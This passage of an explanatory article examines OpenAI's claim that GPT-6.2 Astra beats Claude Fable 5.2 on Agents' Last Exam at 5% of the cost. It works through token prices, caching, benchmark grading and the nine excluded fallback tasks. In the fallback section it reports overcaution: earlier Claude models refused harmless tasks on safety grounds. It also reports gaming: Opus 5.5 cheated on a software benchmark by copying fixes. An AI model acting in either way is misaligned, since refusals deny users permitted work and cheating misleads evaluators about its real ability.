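# OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost

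## The claim and the terms needed to read it

GPT-6.2 Astra is a large language model from OpenAI, meant for long professional jobs such as building a spreadsheet, drafting a legal document or changing a large body of code. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026, together with GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work. One of the results OpenAI published that day compared Astra with Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable public model from its rival Anthropic.

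OpenAI compared the models on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 at "just 5% of the cost", and 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's previous flagship, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI cautioned that Fable's result on the benchmark's leaderboard leaves out nine tasks that used a fallback model, a weaker substitute for Fable.

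At 5% of the cost, work that cost $20 with Fable would have cost $1 with Astra. Yet the two models have the same list prices for input and output, as Willison (2026) pointed out on launch day in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*. If Astra's bill was still a twentieth of Fable's, then Astra used far fewer tokens, or more of its tokens were discounted, or the two bills do not cover the same thing. Checking the claim largely means finding out which of these explains the difference.

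OpenAI's two comparisons also allow a rough comparison between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2. If both use the same GPT-6.2 Astra run, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.3 points above Fable 5.2 and cost more than 15% as much (three times 5%). If "less than a third" means only slightly less, as it usually does, GPT-6 Astra cost about a sixth as much as Fable on the test, despite higher token prices, and much of the cost gap existed before GPT-6.2.

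OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also makes two broader claims. It says that both models "deliver better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens", and that customers can therefore get more done within their usage limits. These claims are separate from the 5% claim, and any of the three could be false while the others were true. The 5% claim concerns Astra, one rival and one test, whereas the claim about output tokens also covers Sol and applies to demanding tasks in general. "Fewer" most naturally means fewer than the models' predecessors used, though OpenAI doesn't specify this in the sentence. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI did compare Sol with its predecessor, saying users can complete more tasks on the same paid plan than with GPT-6.1 Sol. The claim about usage limits also assumes that a plan's limits depend on how many tokens a model uses.

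### The models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 specialised chips. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds it as the model for the hardest projects. OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Sol, the successor to GPT-6.1 Sol, the "go-to model for everyday work".

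Fable 5.2 was eight days old when OpenAI made its comparison. Anthropic launched it on 9 November alongside a sister model, Mythos 5.2. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, described the pair as Anthropic's answer to GPT-6 Astra, with a claim of higher performance at a lower price. Anthropic recommends the pair for the "most ambitious, open-ended technical work" and a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5, for daily tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly judged that Fable would not be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and was suited to difficult, complex or long work. Because Anthropic itself suggests a cheaper model for daily tasks, the 5% figure is no guide to the price gap between the two companies' products in general. This doesn't make the comparison unfair, since OpenAI also sells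 Astra for hard projects.

Nobody disputes that the two belong in the same class. They hold the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure from the research group Epoch AI, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

### How the claim changed in retelling

Within a day, several versions of the claim were circulating. Newsroom America's is nearly complete. It names the benchmark, gives both comparisons, attributes them to OpenAI and keeps the caveat about the nine tasks.

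凤凰网's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.2 Astra和Sol* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site known in English as ifeng, makes a much broader claim in its page title than in its text. The page title, which appears in the browser tab, translates roughly as "benchmark beats Fable 5.2 at only 5% of the cost". It doesn't say which benchmark, or whether there was more than one. The headline above the article limits the claim to "one test". The third paragraph names the test as Agents' Last Exam, gives the cost as "about 5%", and notes that Fable's result excludes nine tasks.

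The Chinese technology site DoNews includes a caveat in its title, which says Astra surpasses Fable 5.2 "in some areas" while costs fall sharply. The text of the report, *OpenAI 发布 GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Sol* (杨, 2026), names the benchmark and gives the 5.5 points and the 5% without that caveat. It also gives the lead over GPT-6 Astra in "percentage points" but the lead over Fable in "points", and it turns the cost relative to GPT-6 Astra into a cost per task. Newsroom America uses only "points" and "cost". The more specific wording in DoNews could lead a reader to think the report had established what OpenAI measured.

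Other outlets led with a different saving. The headline of EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) refers to the cut in Astra's token prices. Those prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's, which brought Astra level with Fable's list price rather than below it. The phrase "the cheaper upgrade" in the headline of Keverenge's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) could refer to either saving. When an article calls Astra cheaper, it helps to check whether the comparison is of the price of a token or the bill for a job, and which model Astra is being compared with.

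### The terms

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and AI companies set prices per million tokens. Output tokens are the ones a model writes, including the billed reasoning it produces before its answer. A one-line reply can therefore use thousands of output tokens if the model reasons at length first.

Cached input is text the model has already processed, for which the customer is charged a reduced price when the model reads it again. Suppose an agent reads a fifty-page contract at each of forty steps. The customer pays the full input price for the first reading and, if the cache works as intended, the reduced price for the other thirty-nine. On long jobs, cached input can make up much of the text a model processes.

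A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent. It gives the model tools, such as a browser or a command line, and controls what the model rereads. OpenAI's harness is Codex, and Anthropic's is Claude Code. The same model can score very differently in different harnesses. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% in the standard harness, which treats all providers alike (Digital Matters, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

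The effort level, such as high, xhigh or max, sets how much a model reasons before it answers. Willison, who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, published the cost of each drawing. Astra's cost 11.55 cents at high, 17.70 cents at xhigh and 88.71 cents at max. The price per token was the same at each level, yet the drawing at max cost more than seven times as much as the one at high. A comparison between two models at different effort levels could show a cost difference that large because of the setting alone.

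A fallback model is a weaker model that answers when safeguards stop the chosen model from handling a request. For instance, Fable 5.2 has safeguards against high-risk cybersecurity work. If a task involves probing a server for weak points, the safeguards may block the request and the fallback model may answer instead. The result then doesn't measure Fable's performance.

Cost per task is the total bill for a set of tasks divided by the number of tasks, including those the model failed. Cost per success is the same bill divided by the number of tasks the model completed correctly. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) gives Fable 5.2's average cost per task as $26.54 on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That figure does not show what a task in Agents' Last Exam costs.

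Agents' Last Exam has two measures of a model's performance. The pass rate is the share of tasks the model completes in full. The score is the average grade over all tasks, with partial credit for unfinished or faulty work. Below, the noun "score" has only this meaning when applied to this benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with a pass rate of 24.0% when the University of California, Berkeley, and more than 300 specialists launched the benchmark, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*.

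An invented example with three models and ten tasks shows how these measures come apart.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bill | $50 | $80 | $90 |
| Tasks completed in full | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Average credit on the other tasks | 50% | 20% | 40% |
| Cost per task | $5.00 | $8.00 | $9.00 |
| Cost per success | $12.50 | $16.00 | $22.50 |
| Pass rate | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Score | 70% | 60% | 64% |

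Model B is ten points ahead of Model A on pass rate and ten points behind it on score, so either company could truthfully announce a ten-point lead. The cost ratio also depends on the measure. B costs 1.6 times as much as A per task but only 1.28 times as much per success, because it succeeds on more tasks.

The cost frontier, also called the Pareto frontier, consists of the models that no other model beats on both result and cost. In the example, A and B are on the frontier when the result is pass rate, because no model is cheaper than A and none passes more tasks than B. Model C is not, because B passes more tasks for less money. When the result is score, only A is on the frontier, because it beats both other models. OpenAI claims that Astra beats Fable on both result and cost on Agents' Last Exam, which would mean Fable is not on that benchmark's cost frontier.

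A usage allowance, which OpenAI calls "usage limits", is the amount of work a subscription plan permits in a given period. If a plan's allowance covers 100 similar jobs each week and a new model uses 20% fewer tokens per job, the same allowance covers 125 jobs, provided that the plan counts all tokens equally. If the plan counts messages instead, the allowance still covers 100 jobs.

### What a checker has to find out

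With the terms in place, the claim leaves five questions open.

1. Which test? The 5% belongs to Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI had already listed that benchmark in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the older model, two months before Fable 5.2 came out, so it did not go looking for a test on which this particular rival does badly. It did choose which comparisons to publish.

2. Which measure? A lead of 5.5 points could be a lead in pass rate or in score, and "cost" could mean cost per task or cost per success. If the 5% is a ratio of costs per task and Astra also has the higher pass rate, then its cost per success is less than 5% of Fable's.

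3. Which settings? The answer has to give the effort level and the harness for each model, and to say whether both models faced the same tasks once the nine exclusions are taken into account.

4. Whose cost estimate? Somebody turned records of token use into dollars. That could be OpenAI or the people who run the benchmark, and the sum depends on whether they charged cached input at the reduced price.

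5. Does the result hold elsewhere? On the Intelligence Index the order of the two models is the reverse: in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 comes first and Astra second. There are also complaints from use. Early testers told of unproductive loops and of tasks that Astra declared finished too soon, as Keverenge reports, though OpenAI believes that some of them missed last-minute improvements to the model. Loops add tokens to the bill, and a job that stops too early may look cheap per task while somebody still has to pay for finishing it.

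## From token prices to the cost of a task

The table gives the standard rates for developers, in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Pricing*.

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |

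The only basic rate that differs between GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 is the price of cached input, which is lower for Fable. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, confirms Fable's price of $0.20. This difference makes the 5% claim harder to explain.

The type of token affects the price far more than the choice between these two models. One million output tokens from Astra cost $40, which would also buy five million tokens of uncached input or 100 million tokens of cached input. With Fable, $40 buys 200 million tokens of cached input. Two jobs with the same total number of tokens can therefore cost very different amounts.

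### Charges and discounts on top of the basic rates

Both companies charge more than the ordinary input price for a cache write, which stores the results of processing text so that the model can reread it at a lower price. The price of a cache write depends on how long the stored text stays available. Prices also differ for very long prompts, faster service and work that can wait.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Fable 5.2 |
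|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache write, short | $10.00 (30 min) | $2.50 (30 min) | $12.50 (30 min) | $10.00 (5 min) |
| Cache write, long | $20.00 (12 hours) | $5.00 (12 hours) | $25.00 (12 hours) | $16.00 (1 hour) |
| Long-prompt surcharge | None listed | None listed | In September; none listed now | None |
| Fast mode | 2× | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| Batch | Half price | Half price | Half price | Half price |

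Caching pays for itself quickly. Suppose ten requests begin with the same long document. Without caching, the customer pays for ten ordinary readings of it. With one short cache write and nine cached readings, the customer pays the equivalent of 1.7 ordinary readings with GPT-6.2 Astra and about 1.5 with Fable.

For an agent, the short cache lifetimes matter more than the write prices. If an agent starts a software test that runs for ten minutes, Anthropic's five-minute cache expires before the test ends, while OpenAI's 30-minute cache does not. For a conversation of 80,000 tokens, the next step with Fable then costs $0.80 in input instead of $0.016, because the conversation has to be written to the cache again. Customers can avoid this by paying for the one-hour cache.

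OpenAI's surcharge for long prompts is the least settled item. In September, according to OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra, a prompt of more than 272,000 tokens doubled the input and cache rates for the whole request and raised the output rate by half. An earlier version of OpenAI's price list had separate columns for these higher rates, but the current version has one standard set of rates per model. This suggests that OpenAI has dropped the surcharge for both GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models. However, an OpenAI help article about ChatGPT Work and Codex lists long context among the things that may cost extra, so anyone who sends very long prompts should check an actual bill. Anthropic states explicitly that it charges the same rate per token for a Fable request of 900,000 tokens as for one of 9,000.

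Fast mode doubles the price of every token in return for quicker output. Ultrafast, an even faster service, costs three times the standard rate for both GPT-6.2 models until the end of February 2027 and six times from March. Batch processing halves the price if the customer can wait for results. It suits a thousand independent questions better than an agent, which can't start a step until it has the result of the previous one. OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests to the GPT-6.2 models if the customer can wait up to two hours, and 40% off if the customer can wait up to eight.

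Smaller charges include 10% extra for processing in a particular region, which both companies add, and $10 per thousand web searches. Even running Fable in fast mode and Astra in batch would make Fable's tokens at most four times as expensive.

### The formula

The token bill for a task is a sum of four products:

cost = uncached input × its price + cached input × its price + cache writes × their price + output × its price

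Each input token belongs in exactly one of the first three terms. OpenAI stresses in its caching guide that the write price replaces the ordinary input price, so charging a token at both rates overstates the bill.

The guide includes an example request with 12,000 input tokens. The model rereads 4,000 of them from the cache, OpenAI stores 3,000 for 30 minutes and 4,000 for 12 hours, and the remaining 1,000 are ordinary input. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rates, that comes to 12.0 cents. Without caching, the same tokens would have cost 9.6 cents, so caching adds 2.4 cents to this request. It saves money later if further requests reuse the stored text.

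### Why an agent's input grows

A language model retains nothing from earlier calls, so at step 40 of a job the harness has to send it the instructions, the tool descriptions and everything from the first 39 steps, including the model's own messages and the tool results. Each new step makes all later prompts longer.

Suppose a hypothetical agent starts with a prompt of 10,400 tokens and works for 100 steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens and a tool returns 300, so each prompt is 800 tokens longer than the last. The final prompt has 89,600 tokens. Together the 100 prompts contain 5 million tokens, although the model has written only 50,000.

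For *n* steps, the total input is 10,400*n* + 400*n*(*n* − 1) tokens. Because of the squared term, the input grows faster than the number of steps. At 200 steps the agent has processed 18 million input tokens, 3.6 times as many as at 100 steps, while its output has doubled.

Caching lowers the price of the repeated text but not the amount of it. At best, the customer pays the cached rate for everything except the new text at each step. In this example, the new text totals 89,600 tokens, or 1.8% of all input, so up to 98.2% could be cached.

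Real jobs usually fall short of that. The cache works only if the beginning of the prompt is exactly the same as before. When a harness shortens the prompt by replacing old parts of the conversation with a summary, the model has to process everything from that point on afresh. With the GPT-6.2 models, OpenAI also charges the uncached rate at every step for instructions in one particular field of the request. If those instructions are 2,000 tokens long, they cost $1.60 over 100 steps, compared with about ten cents if the developer puts them at the start of the conversation, where the cache covers them. For one example agent with many steps, OpenAI reports that more than 90% of input tokens came from the cache.

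### A worked task

Suppose 95% of the 5 million input tokens are cached and the model writes 50,000 output tokens. For simplicity, the table uses the ordinary input rate for the other 250,000 input tokens.

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input (250,000) | $2.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| Cached input (4,750,000) | $4.75 | $1.90 | $0.95 | $0.48 |
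| Output (50,000) | $2.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| **Total** | **$9.75** | **$5.90** | **$4.95** | **$1.48** |
| Total if all uncached input is a short cache write | $10.38 | $6.40 | $5.45 | $1.60 |

With GPT-6 Astra, rereading costs almost twice as much as writing and makes up nearly half the bill. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the two cost about the same. Both models reread 95 tokens for every one they write, so the cached rate has a large effect on the total even though it looks negligible in a price list.

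For the same tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 39% less than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI claimed a larger saving on Agents' Last Exam, with the new model costing less than a third as much as the older one. At standard rates, the price cuts alone can't account for that. The largest cut was 60%, on cached input, so even a job made up entirely of cached input would cost 40% of what it did before. With the mix of tokens in the worked task, GPT-6.2 Astra would also have to use about 45% fewer tokens to cost a third as much.

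The old surcharge for long prompts could also widen the cost gap between the two OpenAI models. If every prompt to GPT-6 Astra had exceeded 272,000 tokens, the worked task would have cost $18.25 at September's rates, and GPT-6.2 Astra's $5.90 would be 32% of that. A job with only prompts that long would be unusual, but anyone comparing the two models needs to know which rates were used to calculate the older model's cost.

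GPT-6.2 Astra costs 19% more than Fable for the same number of tokens. It may not cost more for the same text, because the two companies split text into tokens differently. Anthropic says its recent models split a given text into about 30% more tokens than its earlier ones did. It gives no figure for OpenAI's models, but if Fable needed 30% more tokens than Astra for the same job, its bill would be $6.44, which would make it the more expensive of the two.

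### The price cuts of autumn 2026

These prices result from a rapid series of cuts. Willison notes that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September at $10 for input and $50 for output, the same prices Anthropic charged for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's next model kept those two rates but cut the price of cached input by 75%, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%*. Anthropic's September rate card lists the reduced price as $0.25.

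On 22 September OpenAI cut prices for its cheaper models. GPT-6 Sol launched at $2 and $10, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Luna, meant for large numbers of simple jobs, launched at $0.10 and $0.50. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that OpenAI attributed the cuts to improvements in how it runs and caches its models, and that a spokesperson said the new prices were permanent. OpenAI then halved the price of cached input from $0.20 to $0.10 with GPT-6.1 Sol.

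Prices for the top models also fell in November. On the 9th, Anthropic cut Fable's input and output prices by 20% (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*) and lowered its cached input price to $0.20. For eight days, Fable cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for input and output and, as Forlini points out, 80% less for cached input. On the 17th, OpenAI matched Fable's input and output prices with GPT-6.2 Astra and narrowed the gap on cached input.

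At Anthropic's rates, the cost of the worked task fell from $9.75 with Fable 5 to $6.19 with Fable 5.1 and $4.95 with Fable 5.2. At OpenAI's rates, it fell from $9.75 to $5.90 in one step. Cached input accounts for most of the saving at both companies, though headlines about November's cuts focused mainly on the 20% reduction.

### How much of a twenty-fold gap prices can explain

Token prices can't explain the gap, because input and output cost the same for both models and cached input costs less with Fable. If both models use the same number of each type of token, Astra's bill is one to two times Fable's, depending on how much of the bill is for cached input. With the mix in the worked task, Astra would have to use about one twenty-fourth of Fable's tokens to cost 5% as much.

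The cached rate could help Astra only if the two models got the discount on different shares of their input. Astra's cached rate is exactly one twentieth of Fable's ordinary input rate. So if all of Astra's input were cached, none of Fable's were, and neither model wrote anything, Astra would cost exactly 5% as much as Fable for the same number of tokens. No real job meets those conditions, because a model has to read everything once before it can reread it, and has to write something. In the worked task, Fable would cost $42 with no caching, about seven times Astra's $5.90. If Fable's harness wrote to the cache at every step and the cache always expired before the next one, Fable would cost $52, about eight times Astra's $6.40, with cache-write charges included for both.

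If caching failed for only one of the models, that could therefore explain much of the gap, but on a job like this one, the difference in token counts would still have to account for a factor of two or three. If caching worked equally well for both, the difference in token counts would have to account for the whole gap and a little more.

Even before GPT-6.2, Astra probably used far fewer tokens than Fable. GPT-6 Astra's bill on the benchmark was about a sixth of Fable's, although its tokens are about twice as expensive with the mix in the worked task. If the same mix applied to the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra used only about a twelfth as many tokens.

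Differences of that size are less surprising given that an agent's input grows with each step. Suppose both models add 800 tokens per step and Astra finishes the worked task in 100 steps. Fable's bill would reach twenty times Astra's at about 655 steps, when it would have written 6.5 times as much as Astra and processed about 36 times as much input. A model that checks its work repeatedly or tries several approaches could plausibly take that many extra steps, but confirming that Fable did would require the token totals from the benchmark runs.

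## The test behind the claim and the 5.5-point lead

The tasks in Agents' Last Exam are complete pieces of computer work, such as laying out a circuit board or turning a company's annual filing into structured data. Snorkel AI, a company that makes data and benchmarks for AI developers, helps fund the Berkeley-led project and publishes results on its own site.

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), who introduced the benchmark, argue that AI systems had mastered one test after another with little visible effect on the economy. They attribute much of this gap to the tests, few of which covered paid work.

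### How a job becomes a task

The team started from the US government's 2018 list of occupations and from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. It left out sectors whose core work isn't digital and grouped the remaining jobs by the kind of software work they share, into 55 subfields across 13 domains. By the team's count, 16 earlier benchmarks combined missed 13 of the 55 subfields.

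Specialists then submitted projects they had already finished, which had typically taken days or weeks. The team accepts a project if it reflects how the profession works, would take an expert substantial time, and has a result that a program can check. Rebuilding a particular existing game in other software meets the last condition, because a program can make the same moves in both games and compare the results. "Design a role-playing game with monsters" fails it, because no objective standard exists for a right answer. Engineers turn each accepted project into a runnable task and try it out, and a committee of experts reviews the reference answer and the limits of what the grader accepts.

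In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to start from a list of occupations. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven across the economy, so a test of the best models should concentrate on the fields where those models matter most. They have a competing benchmark to promote, but their point bears on OpenAI's claim because a model can score higher on Agents' Last Exam by improving in fields where few customers would pay for a model as expensive as Astra or Fable.

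The current version's 122 tasks aren't spread evenly across fields either. According to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, business and finance, computing and mathematics, and health and medicine have 19 each, almost half the total. Law has two, so a law firm can learn almost nothing about legal work from the overall result.

### One task from brief to grade

One family of tasks comes from manufacturing. The agent has to write G-code, the instructions that steer a computer-controlled cutting tool, to cut a given part. The family has 18 different parts, each with its own input files and reference, and uses one grading program for all of them.

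The task begins with a fresh virtual machine, a simulated computer with four folders. The first has the input files, which the agent can read but not change. The second has the software, the third is where the agent must save its work, and the fourth, which the agent can't see, has the reference answer. The agent receives a written description of the job and then works much as a person would, using screenshots, a mouse, a keyboard and the command line, until it stops or reaches the five-hour limit.

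The grader checks only the files the agent leaves behind. It doesn't require a particular toolpath, because many paths can produce the same part. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), a transcript of a talk by two of the paper's lead researchers, explains that the grader instead checks that the tool doesn't collide with anything and that the finished shape matches the reference.

The paper describes the usual way of turning such checks into a grade. Work that fails a precondition, such as the absence of collisions, gets a 0 no matter how good the rest is. If the work passes, the grader measures its quality, for example how far the surface deviates from the reference, and awards a grade between 0 and 1.

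Suppose three agents attempt the same part (the grades are invented). The first writes a path that would drive the cutter into a clamp and gets 0. The second avoids collisions but leaves a surface slightly out of tolerance and gets 0.7. The third makes no errors and gets 1. The pass rate is 33%, and the score, which is the average grade, is 57%.

For tasks that accept a range of numerical answers, experts set the range, and any answer within it earns full credit. Some tasks give partial credit for milestones, such as downloading the right file, even if the agent then fails.

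Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of the benchmark's tasks use a language model as a judge, for things like video clips and rendered scenes. Snorkel AI simplifies when it says that the benchmark doesn't use one and that the graders are deterministic, meaning that the same work always gets the same grade. The judge answers only narrow yes-or-no questions, and code adds up the answers, which should leave less room for it to favour a particular style than asking it for an overall grade would.

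### The first version and version 1.1

The team had 1,490 task instances when it wrote the paper and made about 150 of them public. It keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them, and it plans to replace the public set about every six months.

The first version sorted its public tasks into three difficulty tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that the best agents of the time could partly complete, Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks that cover every subfield, and Last-Exam has the 38 hardest. The tiers overlap slightly. In June, most agents passed none of the Last-Exam tasks. By autumn several could pass a few, as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*, the page for the now archived first version, shows. These are its results for GPT-6 Astra:

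| Tier | Pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 52.2% | 82.3% |
| Full-Spectrum | 30.9% | 51.8% |
| Last-Exam | 10.5% | 27.4% |
| All tasks | 34.2% | 59.3% |

Version 1.1 has 122 public tasks. GPT-6 Astra does much better on it than on the other version, with a pass rate of 42.6% and a score of 73.1%, so results from the two versions aren't comparable.

The change of version also changed the models' ranking. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.9 points above GPT-6 Astra on the first version and 1.5 points below it on version 1.1. Neither model had changed, but the difference between their scores shifted by 5.4 points, about the size of the lead OpenAI reported over Fable.

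The tasks in version 1.1 are public, so developers could tune their models to them. In the talk, one of the researchers accepted that people will do this and said rotating the tasks would expose it. The team also gives AI labs full records of their agents' runs so the labs can diagnose failures. None of this shows that OpenAI or Anthropic tuned a model to the test, but a result on new tasks would be better evidence.

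### Why the 5.5 points are probably a lead in score

As Newsroom America and 凤凰网 relay it, OpenAI's published claim gives a lead in points without specifying the measure. The word "scored" doesn't identify the measure, since people use it for any test result.

On 25 November, a summary card on Snorkel AI's site listed pass rates for version 1.1 of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Fable 5.2. The gap is 0.6 points, far from 5.5. A double dagger beside Fable's name refers to a note that doesn't appear with the card. The natural reading is that it concerns the nine tasks OpenAI mentioned, because the arithmetic fits:

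- 58 of 122 tasks is 47.5%, which matches Astra's pass rate.
- No whole number of tasks out of 122 gives 46.9%. The nearest are 57, which gives 46.7%, and 58.
- 53 of 113 tasks is 46.9%, and 113 is 122 minus nine.

This also indicates that OpenAI was comparing results on version 1.1. Its October launch chart for GPT-6.1 Terra still used the first version, according to *Agents' Last Exam*, LLM Reference's page of published results.

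Even if Fable had failed all nine missing tasks, its pass rate over the full set would be 43.4%, 4.1 points below Astra's. So if OpenAI used the same runs as the card, no way of counting the nine tasks could produce a 5.5-point lead in pass rate.

OpenAI's earlier figures also suggest that it reports the score rather than the pass rate. In July it reported 52.7 for GPT-5.6, and Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.6 Sol with a score of 53.6% and a pass rate of 30.6% on the first version. OpenAI reported 60.0 for GPT-6.1 Terra at maximum effort, which is above the highest pass rate of any model in Snorkel AI's table for that version, 38.2%.

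GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate is 4.9 points above GPT-6 Astra's, close to the 5.2 points OpenAI reported for that pair, which is one piece of evidence that OpenAI was comparing pass rates rather than scores. But a lead in pass rate would not explain the comparison with Fable, whereas a lead in score fits everything published so far.

If OpenAI started from the listed score of 73.1% for GPT-6 Astra, its margins imply 78.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 72.8% for Fable 5.2. If that is right, the score column of the benchmark's official leaderboard should show those figures, within rounding. OpenAI presumably meant this leaderboard when it referred to Fable's leaderboard results, because Snorkel AI's copy still had no row for either model six days later, on 23 November.

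People do confuse the two measures. LLM Reference ranks pass rates and scores in a single list, and it shows a rise of 32.60 points between 23 October and 18 November. That is the difference between 43.2, evidently a pass rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 75.8, a score for a Google DeepMind model.

### What a lead in score is worth

Based on these implied scores, Astra's advantage comes almost entirely from partial credit on tasks it didn't pass. Astra would have averaged 59% credit on the 64 tasks it didn't pass, compared with 49% for Fable on the 60 tasks it attempted and didn't pass.

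Whether that matters depends on the work. An analyst may need ten minutes to fix a financial model with one wrong assumption, and an AI model that gets closer to the right answer saves some of that time. But a cutting path that leaves the part out of tolerance may be useless. For finished work that nobody will check, the pass rate is the more relevant measure, and Astra and Fable are nearly tied on it.

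Other models also score close to Astra. Gemini 4 Carbon's 77.4% is less than a point below the score implied for Astra. The card gives Alibaba's Qwen 4 a pass rate of 46.7%, which means it passed one fewer of the 122 tasks than Astra.

### What the nine missing tasks could change

The nine tasks make up 7% of the test. The table shows what Fable's results over all 122 tasks would be in the two extreme cases. Fable's scores and Astra's leads in score are based on the implied figures above.

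| Nine tasks | Fable's pass rate | Astra's lead in pass rate | Fable's score | Astra's lead in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 46.9% | 0.6 points | 72.8% | 5.5 points |
| Fable gets no credit on any | 43.4% | 4.1 points | 67.4% | 10.9 points |
| Fable completes all nine | 50.8% | −3.3 points | 74.8% | 3.5 points |

It is therefore unclear which model has the higher pass rate. If Fable had completed five of the nine tasks, the two models would be tied at 58, and with six, Fable would be ahead. At its success rate on the other 113 tasks, Fable would be expected to complete about four of the nine.

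The lead in score is more secure, because Astra would stay ahead even if Fable earned full marks on all nine tasks. This conclusion doesn't depend on the implied figures. Every completed task earns full credit, so a model's score can't be lower than its pass rate, and Fable's score on the 113 tasks is therefore at least 46.9%. Full marks on nine more tasks would raise it by at most 3.9 points, leaving Astra at least 1.6 points ahead.

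A fairer comparison would leave the nine tasks out for both models. Astra completed 58 tasks in all, but the published totals don't show how many of those were among the nine, so it could have completed anywhere from 49 to 58 of the 113 tasks that count for Fable. Fable completed 53 of them. Astra's score on those 113 tasks would be between 4 and 12 points higher than Fable's.

### Why a fallback model stepped in

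In its caveat, OpenAI doesn't name the nine tasks or explain each fallback, but the sample tasks for version 1.1 show how harmless work might set off Fable's safeguards. In one, the agent investigates a failing payment system by going through its logs, settings and network traces, which an intruder might also do. In another, it analyses a whole genome.

Earlier Claude models had similar trouble. The researchers said in their talk that some versions refused tasks for safety reasons and needed several retries, and that this partly explained why Claude had fallen behind on life-science and visual tasks.

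Such interruptions are more likely in long tasks, because an agent sends a new request at every step and a safeguard could react to any of them. Suppose a safeguard misfires independently on one harmless request in a thousand. Over a task of 100 requests, the chance of at least one misfire is about 10%. Nine fallbacks in 122 tasks are therefore compatible with safeguards that hardly ever interrupt a short conversation.

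The argument for leaving out such tasks is that the benchmark is supposed to measure Fable. Including them would measure a mixture of two models, and the mixture would change whenever Anthropic adjusted its safeguards.

The argument against excluding these tasks is that a customer who sends Fable the same task gets the same mixture. For someone choosing a product, a fallback that fails to finish the job is a product failure. Exclusion also means the models no longer take the same test, and the missing tasks may be easier or harder than average. It could even reward a developer whose safeguards happened to stop the hardest tasks, because its model's average would go up.

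Testers have handled the problem in different ways. Snorkel AI kept Claude Fable 5's results on the first version of Agents' Last Exam but warned that they might understate the model, because Anthropic may have served a less capable variant during the test. Google DeepMind left its safety filters on when it tested its own model on all 122 tasks of version 1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) labels a result for Fable 5.1 "max with fallback", which suggests that the fallback's answers count towards the total.

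Tasks have been excluded from a model's benchmark result before. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* notes that five tasks were removed from Opus 5.5's result on a software benchmark because the model had repeatedly cheated, for example by copying fixes from newer releases of the software. That case is different because a task the model cheated on can fairly count as a failure, whereas a task that a safeguard interrupted may never have tested the model.

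Publishing two results would serve both purposes. The first would compare all the models on the 113 tasks that Fable handled itself. The second would cover all 122 tasks and score whatever answer the customer would have received. Comparing one model's score on 113 tasks with a rival's score on 122 serves neither purpose especially well. Reporting costs both ways would help too, because the cost comparison also depends on whether the other nine tasks count for both models.

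### How much of the lead could be chance

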